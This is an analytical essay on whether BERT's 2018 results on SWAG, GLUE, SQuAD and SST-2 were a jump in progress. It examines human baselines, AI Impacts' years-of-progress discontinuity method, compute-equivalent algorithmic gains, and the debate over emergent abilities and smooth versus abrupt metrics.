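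The effect of voting is easier to see here than on GLUE, because *SWAG* also reports a score of 82.8 for one worker. That must be an average over the five, since nobody can get 82.8 questions right out of 100. Combining the same people's answers raised the score by 5.2 points to 88, much as combining several networks raises a system's score. If each worker had been right 82.8% of the time and their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right on about 96% of questions. The workers must therefore often have missed the same questions, perhaps because those questions were ambiguous or had doubtful labels.

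| Human baseline on SWAG | Score | Share of the gap left by GPT (78.0) that BERT closed |
|---|---|---|
| Average single worker | 82.8 | 173% |
| Expert | 85.0 | 119% |
| Majority of five workers | 88.0 | 83% |

With so few questions, nobody can say firmly whether BERT had reached human level on SWAG.

### Do such baselines support claims of superhuman performance?

By early 2023 the human baseline had fallen to 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) argues that results like these don't justify calling systems superhuman. It focuses on SQuAD and SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and lists conditions that put people at a disadvantage or helped machines.

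Researchers found that people usually took only a small part of each test. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions in SuperGLUE, they answered 100 items, or 3% of the test set. The rule for combining answers also varied, with a majority vote on most tasks but an average of individual scores on WiC, a task about word meanings. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others, and the makers of MultiRC, another reading task, didn't report it. Some official answers were wrong. In one BoolQ item, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo according to the passage, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash one's hair with it is "true".

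These complaints differ in strength. Testing people on a random subset adds noise but isn't unfair in itself, because the subset is as likely to raise their score as to lower it. People scored 89.0 on the 100 BoolQ items, with a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the best system's 92.4 is only about one standard error higher. Low pay may well have made workers careless, but Tedeschi and colleagues offer no experiment in which better pay raised the scores. Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because a system can learn to reproduce them, while a person who reads the passage carefully will be marked wrong.

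A small bias in the human baseline can change whether a model appears to beat people. DeBERTa's half-point lead over people on SuperGLUE would have disappeared if better-prepared people had scored about four points higher on MultiRC alone (the author's arithmetic).

Tedeschi and colleagues also doubt that a high score shows understanding, whatever the baseline. They cite work in which BERT did well on inference tests by relying on superficial cues, then fell to chance or below on examples where those cues were misleading. They want systems to explain their answers before anyone calls them superhuman. This requirement is much stricter than beating a score, and it is hard to apply because, as they concede, a system's explanation often doesn't reflect how it reached the answer.

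They conclude that the existing comparisons can't show that systems are better than people, and that without fair experiments one can't claim that people are still better either.

### The case for a conservative baseline

Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative in the title of their paper, meaning that most people could beat it with more training. Such a baseline is useful for their purpose, which was to find out whether GLUE still had room for progress. If people with 20 examples and a page of instructions outperform the best system, there must be room, and nobody can object that the people were unusually skilled. The procedure is also cheap enough to repeat on every task, which makes the nine scores easier to compare than if linguists had done one task and casual readers the next.

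The drawback is that a low estimate of human performance can show that people are ahead of a system, but not that a system has overtaken them. In May 2019, the estimate of 87.1 was enough to infer that people were ahead of MT-DNN, which scored 83.9. XLNet's score of 88.4 a few weeks later was not enough to infer that systems had overtaken people in general. XLNet had overtaken the majority vote of lightly trained crowdworkers, on an average that included Quora Question Pairs, a task those workers had never really learned.

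A low human baseline does less harm when one compares steps on a single test by the fraction of the total gap each step closed, because the ratios between the steps stay the same. Those ratios can change when each step is measured as a share of the gap that remained before it.

### What a better baseline would report

Tedeschi and colleagues recommend treating human scores as carefully as system scores. Benchmark makers should train and pay people well enough to get their best work, and should report how many people took part, how they were recruited, what they knew, what instructions they had and how their answers were combined into one score. They should also balance easy and hard items and replace test sets periodically.

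The most useful recommendation for measuring progress is to publish every person's individual answers. Other researchers could then compare the scores of the best worker, the average worker and the majority. The reported GLUE baseline covers only the majority. If individual workers on GLUE trailed the majority by 5.2 points, as they did on SWAG, the average worker would have scored about 81.9. BERT would have been 1.4 points short of that in October 2018, and the first version of MT-DNN, at 82.7, would have passed it in February 2019, before Nangia and Bowman had published a human baseline.

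## Years-of-progress equivalents

A gain of 7.7 points is remarkable on a test where scores had been rising by one point a year, but ordinary where they had been rising by two points a month. The years-of-progress equivalent captures this difference by dividing the gain by the speed of earlier progress:

years-of-progress equivalent = gain / yearly rate of the earlier trend

Subtracting the years since the previous record gives the discontinuity size, which is how far ahead of schedule the result arrived.

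The best-known version of this method comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence might develop. To learn how often technologies jump, its researchers applied the method to records for ships, bridges, explosives and much else.

### How AI Impacts measures a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a calculation with five steps:

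1. Choose a metric and collect its record values with their dates.
2. Choose the shape of the earlier trend, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, and the window of years it covers.
3. Calculate the yearly rate as the average between the first and last points in the window. (AI Impacts doesn't fit a line to the points in between.)
4. Divide the new gain by that rate.
5. Subtract the years that have passed since the previous record.

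In its example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier trend had been exponential, growing by a third of a percent a year (two units at a level of 600), reaching 800 would take about 86 years and the discontinuity would be 81 years (the author's calculation).

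Because of the last step, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as discontinuous.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. It doesn't judge a point with fewer than two predecessors, because one earlier point isn't enough to calculate a rate. It also leaves out points where it expects earlier data to be missing.

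A result can be well ahead of the best-guess trend without being surprising, if the earlier points were too few or too scattered to extrapolate with confidence. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges it a clear departure from an established trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends and finds 88 substantial discontinuities, of which only 20 are robust. The 88 also overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain them.

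### Metric, shape and window

The choice of metric can create a jump. AI Impacts calculates that the transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was 2,085 years ahead of trend in the speed of sending a short message. But Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

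The number of years also depends on the shape of the assumed trend. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But Grace notes that the Royal Navy ships used for comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Against a hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

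The size of a jump in years of progress depends on which past records are used to fit the trend. For land speed records, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more when it treated all the records as one straight line, but found four when it split them into several lines.

A steep recent trend can make a large step look small. In 1987 a new superconductor raised the highest known working temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. Over the following years the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate the same step would equal only about ten years of progress (author's calculation).

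### AlexNet on three scales

AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, is the AI Impacts case most similar to the question about BERT. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every entry in the two earlier contests had mislabelled at least 25%. Many people regard AlexNet as the start of the deep-learning era.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's result on three scales. AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the trend in the raw error rate, 4 years in the logarithm of the error rate, and 6 years in the inverse of the error rate, which is the average number of images per mistake. All three are well below the ten-year threshold.

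The three figures differ because the scales give different weight to progress near the top. On the raw scale, a drop from 20% to 10% errors is twice as large as a drop from 10% to 5%. The two drops are equal in log error, and in inverse error the first is half as large as the second. Since each new record is higher than the last, a scale that gives more weight to progress near the top makes the newest step look larger relative to the earlier trend.

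AI Impacts considers the log and inverse scales more plausible because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The data couldn't show which scale was right, because only two contests had taken place before AlexNet, and two points fit a straight line on any scale.

### SQuAD: a steep trend

According to the AI Index (2021), the best F1 score on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.22 in September 2018. The system that passed the human score was presumably the ensemble scoring 91.7 that BERT had to beat. OpenCodePapers' *question answering on squad11 dev*, an online table of results, dates BERT to 11 October 2018.

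The record therefore rose by 23.95 points in 25 months, or 0.96 points a month. At that rate, BERT's further 1.5 points were worth about 1.6 months. They were worth 3.7 months in log error and 7.4 months in inverse error. Taking off roughly a month for the time since the previous record leaves between 0.6 and 6.4 months. (The author made all the conversions of language scores into months and years.)

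A score from the middle of the period helps somewhat in choosing between the scales. A straight line from August 2016 to September 2018 would put the November 2017 record at 82.1 if drawn in raw points, 85.7 in log error and 88.2 in inverse error. The combined ELMo system scored 87.4 that month. Inverse error comes closest and raw points are furthest off, so the raw-point estimate of 1.6 months is the least trustworthy of the three. One intermediate score is a weak test, though AlexNet's record didn't allow any such test.

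Changing the window moves the raw figure in both directions:

| Start of the trend | Raw error | Log error | Inverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 (67.75) | 1.6 months | 3.7 months | 7.4 months |
| November 2017 (87.4) | 3.5 months | 4.8 months | 6.5 months |

The scales agree better over the shorter window because the score changed less. If the window started instead from the first simple model's score of 51.0 in mid-2016, BERT's gain would be worth one month of progress in raw points. That would put BERT on schedule, since about a month had passed.

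SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, shows more clearly how a steep trend makes a jump look small. Devlin and colleagues report a gain of 5.1 points, more than three times the gain on version 1.1. But the AI Index puts the best score at 66.3 in May 2018, and by 10 December the best system without BERT had reached 78.0. At that rate of at least 1.7 points a month, BERT's gain was equal to at most three months of progress. Many teams had turned to the new test and were making quick early gains. The same gain on a test that researchers had worked on for ten years might have equaled several years of progress.

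### GLUE: two months of history

GLUE had only two record scores before BERT, the minimum AI Impacts accepts for a trend: the launch baseline's 70.0 in April 2018 and GPT's 72.8 in June. Scores rose 1.4 points a month between them, so BERT's 7.7-point gain equals 5.5 months of progress at that rate. BERT came four months after GPT, which puts it about six weeks ahead of the trend. It was 2.8 months ahead when measured in log error and 4.5 months ahead in inverse error.

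There is almost no support for the estimate of BERT's lead over the trend as six weeks, which seems tiny for the step that looked most like a jump in absolute points. If the benchmark launched at the start of April and GPT came at the end of June, BERT was nearly five months early. If the benchmark launched at the end of April and GPT came at the start of June, BERT was more than six weeks late. The result also depends on WNLI, the small pronoun task. If GPT had given the constant answer on WNLI, it would have scored about 74.0 overall, and the trend would have been 2.0 points a month. BERT's remaining 6.5-point gain would then have been worth 3.3 months of progress, slightly less than the time it took.

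The window can be longer if one accepts the scores of older methods that Wang and colleagues later ran on GLUE. Averaged GloVe vectors, from 2014, scored 58.9, and GPT scored 13.9 points higher about four years later. At that rate, BERT's gain is worth 2.2 years of progress, and it arrived almost two years early. A third estimate, starting from InferSent, a 2017 method that scored 63.9, has BERT arriving about half a year early.

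| Start of the GLUE trend | Points a year before BERT | BERT ahead of trend, raw points |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe average (2014) | 3.5 | 1.9 years |
| InferSent (2017) | 8.9 | 0.5 years |
| GLUE launch (April 2018) | 16.8 | 0.1 years |

If anything, the longer windows understate BERT's lead. Had teams competed on GLUE in those years, they would probably have beaten these simple encoders. The record would then have started higher and risen more slowly up to GPT, and BERT's gain would have equaled more time at that rate. There is no true rate to recover because nobody ran the competition then, but the table shows that the choice of starting point alone can change the estimate from six weeks to almost two years.

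Later steps on GLUE show that the method's result depends on the preceding trend and the time since the last record, as well as the size of the gain. BERT steepened the trend to about 1.75 points a month since GLUE's launch. At that rate, MT-DNN's gain of 2.2 points in February 2019 was equivalent to only five weeks of progress, but it came four and a half months after BERT, so it was more than three months late. XLNet's score of 88.4 in early July was about three months early, twice as early as BERT had been, whether measured in raw points or log error (although other entries may have come between it and the 83.9 of late May). BERT's gain was much larger in absolute points, but XLNet's came only six weeks after the previous record in the table.

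### SST-2: five years and a missing date

On SST-2, the film-review test, the best score rose from 85.4 in 2013 to 93.2 before BERT. The 93.2 score predates GPT, but its exact date is uncertain. When AI Impacts knows only that progress happened between two dates, it uses the later one, which here is June 2018.

From mid-2013, the trend was a gain of 7.8 points in five years. BERT's 1.7-point gain equals 1.1 years of progress in raw error, 1.9 years in log error and 3.1 years in inverse error. Subtracting the four months since June leaves BERT 0.8, 1.5 and 2.8 years ahead of the trend, respectively.

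These are the largest figures for BERT on any of the three tests, apart from the GLUE trend that starts with GloVe. BERT's gain on SST-2 was its second smallest, but it equals more years of progress because SST-2 scores had been rising slowly. The figures also depend on the date of the 93.2 score, which is missing. If that score was already a year old in June 2018, the earlier trend was steeper and more time had passed since the record. BERT would then be half a year late in raw error, two months early in log error and 1.2 years early in inverse error.

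A nearly flat trend can produce a much more extreme result. On SNLI, the photo-caption entailment test, ELMo raised the best single-model score by 0.1 points, from 88.6 to 88.7. If that took six months, MT-DNN's later gain of 2.9 points was worth 14.5 years of progress. Subtracting the year that had passed would leave 13.5 years, still above AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. But 0.1 points is well within the noise, and other systems probably raised the record during 2018. AI Impacts' rule on missing data would exclude this case, and a researcher checking for robustness should too.

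### Why the ten-year threshold doesn't fit

None of BERT's results comes near ten years, and in raw points none of them could have. A perfect score on SQuAD 1.1 would have been a gain of 8.3 points, which is less than nine months of progress at the earlier rate. On GLUE, a score of 100 would have been worth about 19 months, and on SST-2 a little over four years. In general, if a score has risen from s₀ to s in T years, the largest possible equivalent in raw points is

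T × (100 − s) / (s − s₀)

A short history and a high score both keep the years-of-progress equivalent small. Log error and inverse error avoid the limit set by a high score because both are unbounded as errors approach zero. Even so, a step worth ten years of progress on SQuAD, measured in log error, would have required cutting errors by a factor of nearly 700, and wrong labels alone would probably have prevented that.

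The ten-year threshold suits the material AI Impacts collected. Its structure heights go back thousands of years, and its records for ships of the line run from 1637 to 1876. Over such periods, a jump equal to ten years of progress is modest. The collection includes one long series for software, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which also has no ten-year discontinuity. Chess ratings have no fixed maximum, so the lack of a discontinuity there is more informative than the lack of one on SQuAD.

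A threshold for language tests would have to be relative. One option is to divide the years-of-progress equivalent by the time since the last record, which gives the pace of the new step as a multiple of the trend. BERT's pace on GLUE was 1.4 times the trend from launch to GPT in raw points. On SQuAD 1.1, it was between 1.6 and 7.4 times the trend, depending on the scale. Division matches the definition of a jump more directly because it compares the gain with what the trend would have produced in the same time. However, it gives an enormous pace to any record set the day after another. Subtraction avoids that problem, so the two calculations are best read together.

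### Years of algorithmic progress

Researchers have also used compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, to express advances in years. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. Dividing this gain by the usual rate at which methods become more efficient converts it into years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind GPT and BERT. They gathered results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that uses a model's size, training data and year to predict its error at guessing text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

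Another version of the formula multiplies the error by a constant whenever a model is a Transformer. In the best fit, this constant lowers the error by 4.6%. Error falls so slowly as compute grows that an older design would need 7.2 times the compute to make up the difference, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7 times.

The conversion into years is

years = log₂(compute-equivalent gain) × halving time in years

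A 7.2-fold gain equals 2.85 halvings, or 2.0 years of progress. Ho and colleagues get "nearly two years" by instead comparing the logarithm of the gain with that of all algorithmic gains over nine years. Uncertainty in the gain alone gives a range of 1.2 to 3.9 years (author's calculation).

AI Impacts would measure a discontinuity against only the trend before 2017 and subtract the elapsed time. Ho and colleagues' two-year figure subtracts no elapsed time and uses a rate fitted to the whole period, including the Transformer and the models that followed, so it is not a discontinuity size in AI Impacts' sense. When they fitted the rate without Transformers, they got 8.8 months, but the 95% range of −30.6 to 34.8 months is too wide to use. They also warn that their method can't reliably measure single innovations and that experiments would do it better.

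### A gain that depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran such experiments. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017, at a range of sizes. For each design they fitted

error above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

where C is compute and the minimum is the error that would remain however large the model. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the Transformer's gain is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.9 (the author's calculation from their fits).

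The Transformer therefore has no single compute-equivalent gain. The last column below converts the published gains into years using the 8.4-month halving time from Ho and colleagues.

| Where the gain applies | Transformer's gain | Years of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' overall estimate | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, easier error target | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, harder error target | 29 | 3.4 |
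| Gundlach and colleagues, compute levels of 2017 | 77 | 4.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, compute levels of 2023 | 352 | 5.9 |

Gundlach and colleagues say that Ho and colleagues credit the Transformer with a 60-fold gain, but the figure in Ho and colleagues' paper is 7.2. The 60 may come from an earlier translation study cited in that paper, in which a Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a network from 2014.

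The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, and the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as BERT-large. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by a quarter, holding the fit fixed at the low end of their data, their estimate for all algorithmic gains up to 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, since few people have studied how to scale them.

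If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does grow with compute, one invention can look like a staircase. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the advantage would grow by nearly 50% a year without any new ideas (again the author's calculation). A researcher who tested both designs on a small budget in 2017 would have seen about an 8-fold gain, and the rest would have arrived gradually as budgets rose.

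The rate used for the conversion has the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use one further improvement, which doubles efficiency at every size. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. A new method that doubled efficiency would be worth 1.4 years of progress at the first rate, but would have no equivalent in years at the second, because that rate is zero.

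The step also appears at a different point in compute-equivalent years than in benchmark scores. GPT and BERT are both Transformers, so GPT already had any gain from that design in June 2018. None of these estimates covers what BERT added, mainly a new training task and more text.

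## Smooth underlying measures beneath abrupt task scores

As a language model grows, its error at predicting text usually falls gradually, but its score on a task can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. The same series of models can show both patterns because a scoring rule can turn similar improvements in prediction into very different gains in score. If that happened on the tests of 2018, part of BERT's apparent jump came from the scoring.

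### When every token must be right

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If a network gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. For an answer of L tokens,

accuracy = p^L

Researchers usually measure prediction by the loss, the average of −ln p over many tokens. Perplexity is e^(loss). If all the tokens are equally hard, p is e^(−loss) and the accuracy is e^(−L × loss). The table uses invented numbers in which the loss halves each time the network becomes ten times larger.

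| Relative size | Loss | Chance of getting one token right | Wrong tokens per ten | Ten-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 60.7% |

The chance of getting one token right (third column) rises by less at each step, while the share of fully correct answers (last column) rises by more. Progress would therefore seem to be slowing down or speeding up depending on which column a reader looked at.

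A small test makes progress look more abrupt. On 100 questions, the smallest network would score exactly zero about 97% of the time, so its slight ability would go unnoticed. The formula p^L is only approximate because mistakes tend to cluster. A network that misunderstands a question will get several tokens wrong at once, so more answers are fully right than the formula predicts.

This mechanism explains little of BERT's improvement. On SST-2, SNLI, MultiNLI, SWAG and all nine GLUE tasks, each answer is a single choice or rating, so L is 1. SQuAD is a partial exception, because an exact match requires both ends of the answer to be right. But BERT's ensemble beat the best published ensemble by 5.1 points in exact match and 4.7 in F1, so requiring an exact match enlarged the gain only slightly.

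### An S-shaped curve from ability to score

Multiple-choice scores can be abrupt for a different reason. A system gets full marks for a question if it gives the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains more generally that a continuous score can change smoothly while the share of items above a threshold changes sharply.

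A whole test softens these thresholds, because systems cross them on easy items first and on hard items later. The result is usually an S-shaped curve, for which a common formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

When a is 1, raising ability one unit at a time from three units below the test's difficulty to three units above it gives scores of 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95. The gain per unit rises from 7 points to 23, then falls back to 7. The closer the items are in difficulty, the larger a is and the steeper the curve. When a is 3, two units of ability take the score from 5 to 95.

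RTE, GLUE's small entailment task, may contain an example of progress hidden at the bottom of such a curve. Guessing between its two possible answers scores about 50. In the BERT paper's table, the ELMo system scored 56.8, GPT 56.0, BERT-base 66.4 and BERT-large 70.1. On RTE alone, progress appears to have come suddenly with BERT. Yet on MultiNLI, which tests much the same skill, GPT had already gained 5.7 points over the ELMo system. GPT may have been better at inference but still not good enough to score higher on RTE. Alternatively, RTE may have too few training examples for GPT to have learned the task, in which case BERT's improvement there was real and sudden.

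The overall GLUE score is harder to explain this way. It moved between 70 and 84, where the curve bends only gently, and BERT's step is still the largest of the three after conversion to log-odds, which straightens the curve.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated both effects mainly in later and larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models lacked an ability and larger ones had it. They called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

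Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. They tested four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

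"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, over 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing rules, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. That figure would mean less if most BIG-Bench results used those two rules anyway. A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models on tasks where multiple-choice scoring had shown a jump. The jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, and so improves as the model gets closer.

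Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They trained small image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, then counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff. By that measure, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as size increased.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages, not that large models can't have emergent abilities. It also warns that anyone who searches enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find a few jumps by chance. It puts the number of combinations in BIG-Bench at around a million, although the figures it gives multiply to about 88,000. The same warning applies to picking out the test on which BERT gained the most.

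Wei and colleagues had already considered one part of this explanation, the lack of partial credit. They called it incomplete at best, because emergence also appears on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice scoring has its own threshold.

The most direct counter-evidence is in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues. They tested models at intermediate points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese. Accuracy, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score all improved markedly once the training loss fell below a certain level, so continuous scoring doesn't always remove the jump. But loss falls gradually, so once researchers have located the threshold, they can predict when the next model will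 cross it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the mirage argument is mainly about unpredictability. If a better metric makes a change predictable, surprise is no longer a reason to call it emergent.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that accuracy can mislead, but still reports discontinuous changes in measures taken inside the network. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and internal representations during single training runs. It remains unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in how a model works.

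Even the definition of a jump is in dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues used an existing emergence score, which divides the whole rise by the typical step:

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

The score is negative if performance falls with size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 would get only 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, despite the leap at the end. The GLUE record of 70.0, 72.8, 80.5 and 83.9 gets 4.1, while an even staircase of four scores would get 3 (the author's calculations). By this standard, GLUE is much closer to a staircase than to the survey's example, though the formula was meant for models of increasing size, not for records ordered by date.

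None of these studies re-scored systems from 2018. The published results from that year are accuracies, F1 scores and correlations, so a Brier score can't be calculated from them.

### BERT in six sizes

One direct comparison of a smooth measure with task scores comes from the period itself. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in six sizes and reported how well each network predicted hidden words and how it scored on three GLUE tasks. The task scores are development-set averages over five fine-tuning runs. Networks with the same number of layers differ in other design details, such as layer width.

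| Masked-word perplexity | Typical probability of the right word piece | MultiNLI | SST-2 | MRPC | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.84 | 17% | 77.9 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 3 |
| 5.24 | 19% | 80.6 | 90.7 | 82.2 | 6 |
| 4.68 | 21% | 81.9 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 6 |
| 3.99 | 25% | 84.4 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 12 |
| 3.54 | 28% | 85.7 | 93.3 | 86.9 | 12 |
| 3.23 | 31% | 86.6 | 93.7 | 87.8 | 24 |

As perplexity fell from 5.84 to 3.23, all three task scores rose at every step. (The author calculated the typical probability, a geometric mean, as the reciprocal of perplexity.) On MultiNLI, a straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of perplexity fits all six networks to within 0.7 points, by the author's calculation. So between 78% and 87% accuracy, MultiNLI's scoring did not turn small improvements in prediction into large gains in accuracy. On this line, a gain of 4.6 points, equal to BERT's lead over GPT,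 corresponds to a 28% fall in perplexity, a large improvement on either measure.

But all six networks share one design, one training task and one body of text, so the comparison shows the effect of enlarging BERT, not of moving from GPT to BERT. GPT can't go on the same line because its perplexity measures a different task, predicting the next word from the words before it. The six networks also don't form a trend over time.

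Another experiment in the BERT paper tests the change of method more directly. Devlin and colleagues trained two networks of BERT-base's size on the same text, without BERT's additional task of judging whether one sentence follows another. One network recovered hidden words using the text on both sides, and the other predicted words from left to right, like GPT. The two-sided network scored 0.5 points higher on SST-2, 1.8 on MultiNLI, 9.0 on MRPC and 10.1 on SQuAD. Adding a layer that reads in both directions to the left-to-right network cut the SQuAD difference to 3.0 points but made its MRPC score slightly worse. A larger BERT improved on all three tasks tested by fairly similar amounts, while the new training method helped some tasks far more than others. A single smooth measure is therefore a poor guide to how a change of method will affect different tasks.

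### The Penn Treebank dispute of 2021

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, published a discussion about whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden leaps. Christiano expected gradual progress. In the public comments that followed, people debated GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and whether a smooth trend in perplexity meant anything.

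Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, plotted perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text for testing language models. He found roughly steady progress from 2014 onwards, with no obvious change of pace when the first Transformer language models appeared in late 2017 and 2018. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by one or two years of ordinary progress. Barnett allowed that progress might have sped up after 2017, because a change of pace would be hard to see in data that began only around 2013.

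One or two years is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which is fair evidence that neither the Transformer nor GPT-3 was a large jump in text prediction. It isn't evidence about BERT, because Penn Treebank perplexity normally measures next-word prediction, which BERT wasn't trained to do.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that perplexity was the wrong quantity. He said nobody could tell from the loss on the Penn Treebank that a model at 0.80 bits per character would be useful when one at 0.90 mostly isn't. A forecaster asked when language models would solve a well-known reasoning test, learn new tasks from a few examples or break into computers could only answer that the loss would keep falling. Yudkowsky agreed, and compared the gradualist argument to a shell game in which people point to smooth underlying trends and then expect abilities to improve smoothly too. He accepted that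 someone who had watched the same history on other planets could have predicted the jumps in ability from the smooth trends, but nobody had.

BERT's six sizes allow a small test of Gwern's objection. A straight line relating perplexity to MultiNLI score, fitted to the four smallest networks, predicts scores of 86.5 and 88.0 for the two largest. The actual scores were 85.7 and 86.6, so the predictions are 0.8 and 1.4 points too high (again the author's calculation). Perplexity can therefore predict a task score if several earlier networks of the same kind have already scored well above chance on that task. It can't predict an ability that every earlier network lacked, which is what Gwern was asking about.

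Gwern also argued that a smooth trend is made of many S-shaped curves, one for each new idea, and continues only if someone finds the next idea in time. This is plausible, and it means that individual inventions can be important even if Barnett's chart shows a straight line. But a jump is a departure from the earlier trend, so if large inventions arrived regularly before 2018, another one in 2018 would count as a step on the staircase.

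Christiano told Yudkowsky he was happy to predict how much people would pay for AI, how many jobs it would do or how it would score on any existing benchmark. If those were the wrong quantities, he wanted Yudkowsky to propose other measurable ones. Another commenter asked for a bet on a specific jump defined in advance. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the right milestones are much harder to identify beforehand than afterwards. Christiano's request seems reasonable to me, because nobody can compare an unmeasured ability with a trend. But it doesn't fully answer Gwern, since a benchmark can be easy to forecast and still miss what people care about.

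Barnett pointed to Google research on a chatbot, in which perplexity had an almost linear relationship with people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were. He expected sharp exceptions to be rare and named arithmetic as a possible one. Two years later, Schaeffer and colleagues found that arithmetic also improved smoothly when they gave credit for partly correct answers. This supports Barnett's view of the underlying progress, but all-or-nothing scoring is still the relevant measure for someone who needs a correct sum.

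One commenter gave Elo ratings in Go as an example of a useful trend. Go programs and professional players are rated on the same scale. If a program starts 400 points below a professional and gains 200 points a year, the standard formula predicts that it will win 9% of games in the first year, then 24%, 50%, 76% and 91%. The win rate rises abruptly, but anyone with the ratings can predict the increase. In 2021 nobody had a similar formula for predicting useful abilities from perplexity.

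### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, provides a similar formula for tests. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In the simplest version, the Rasch model,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

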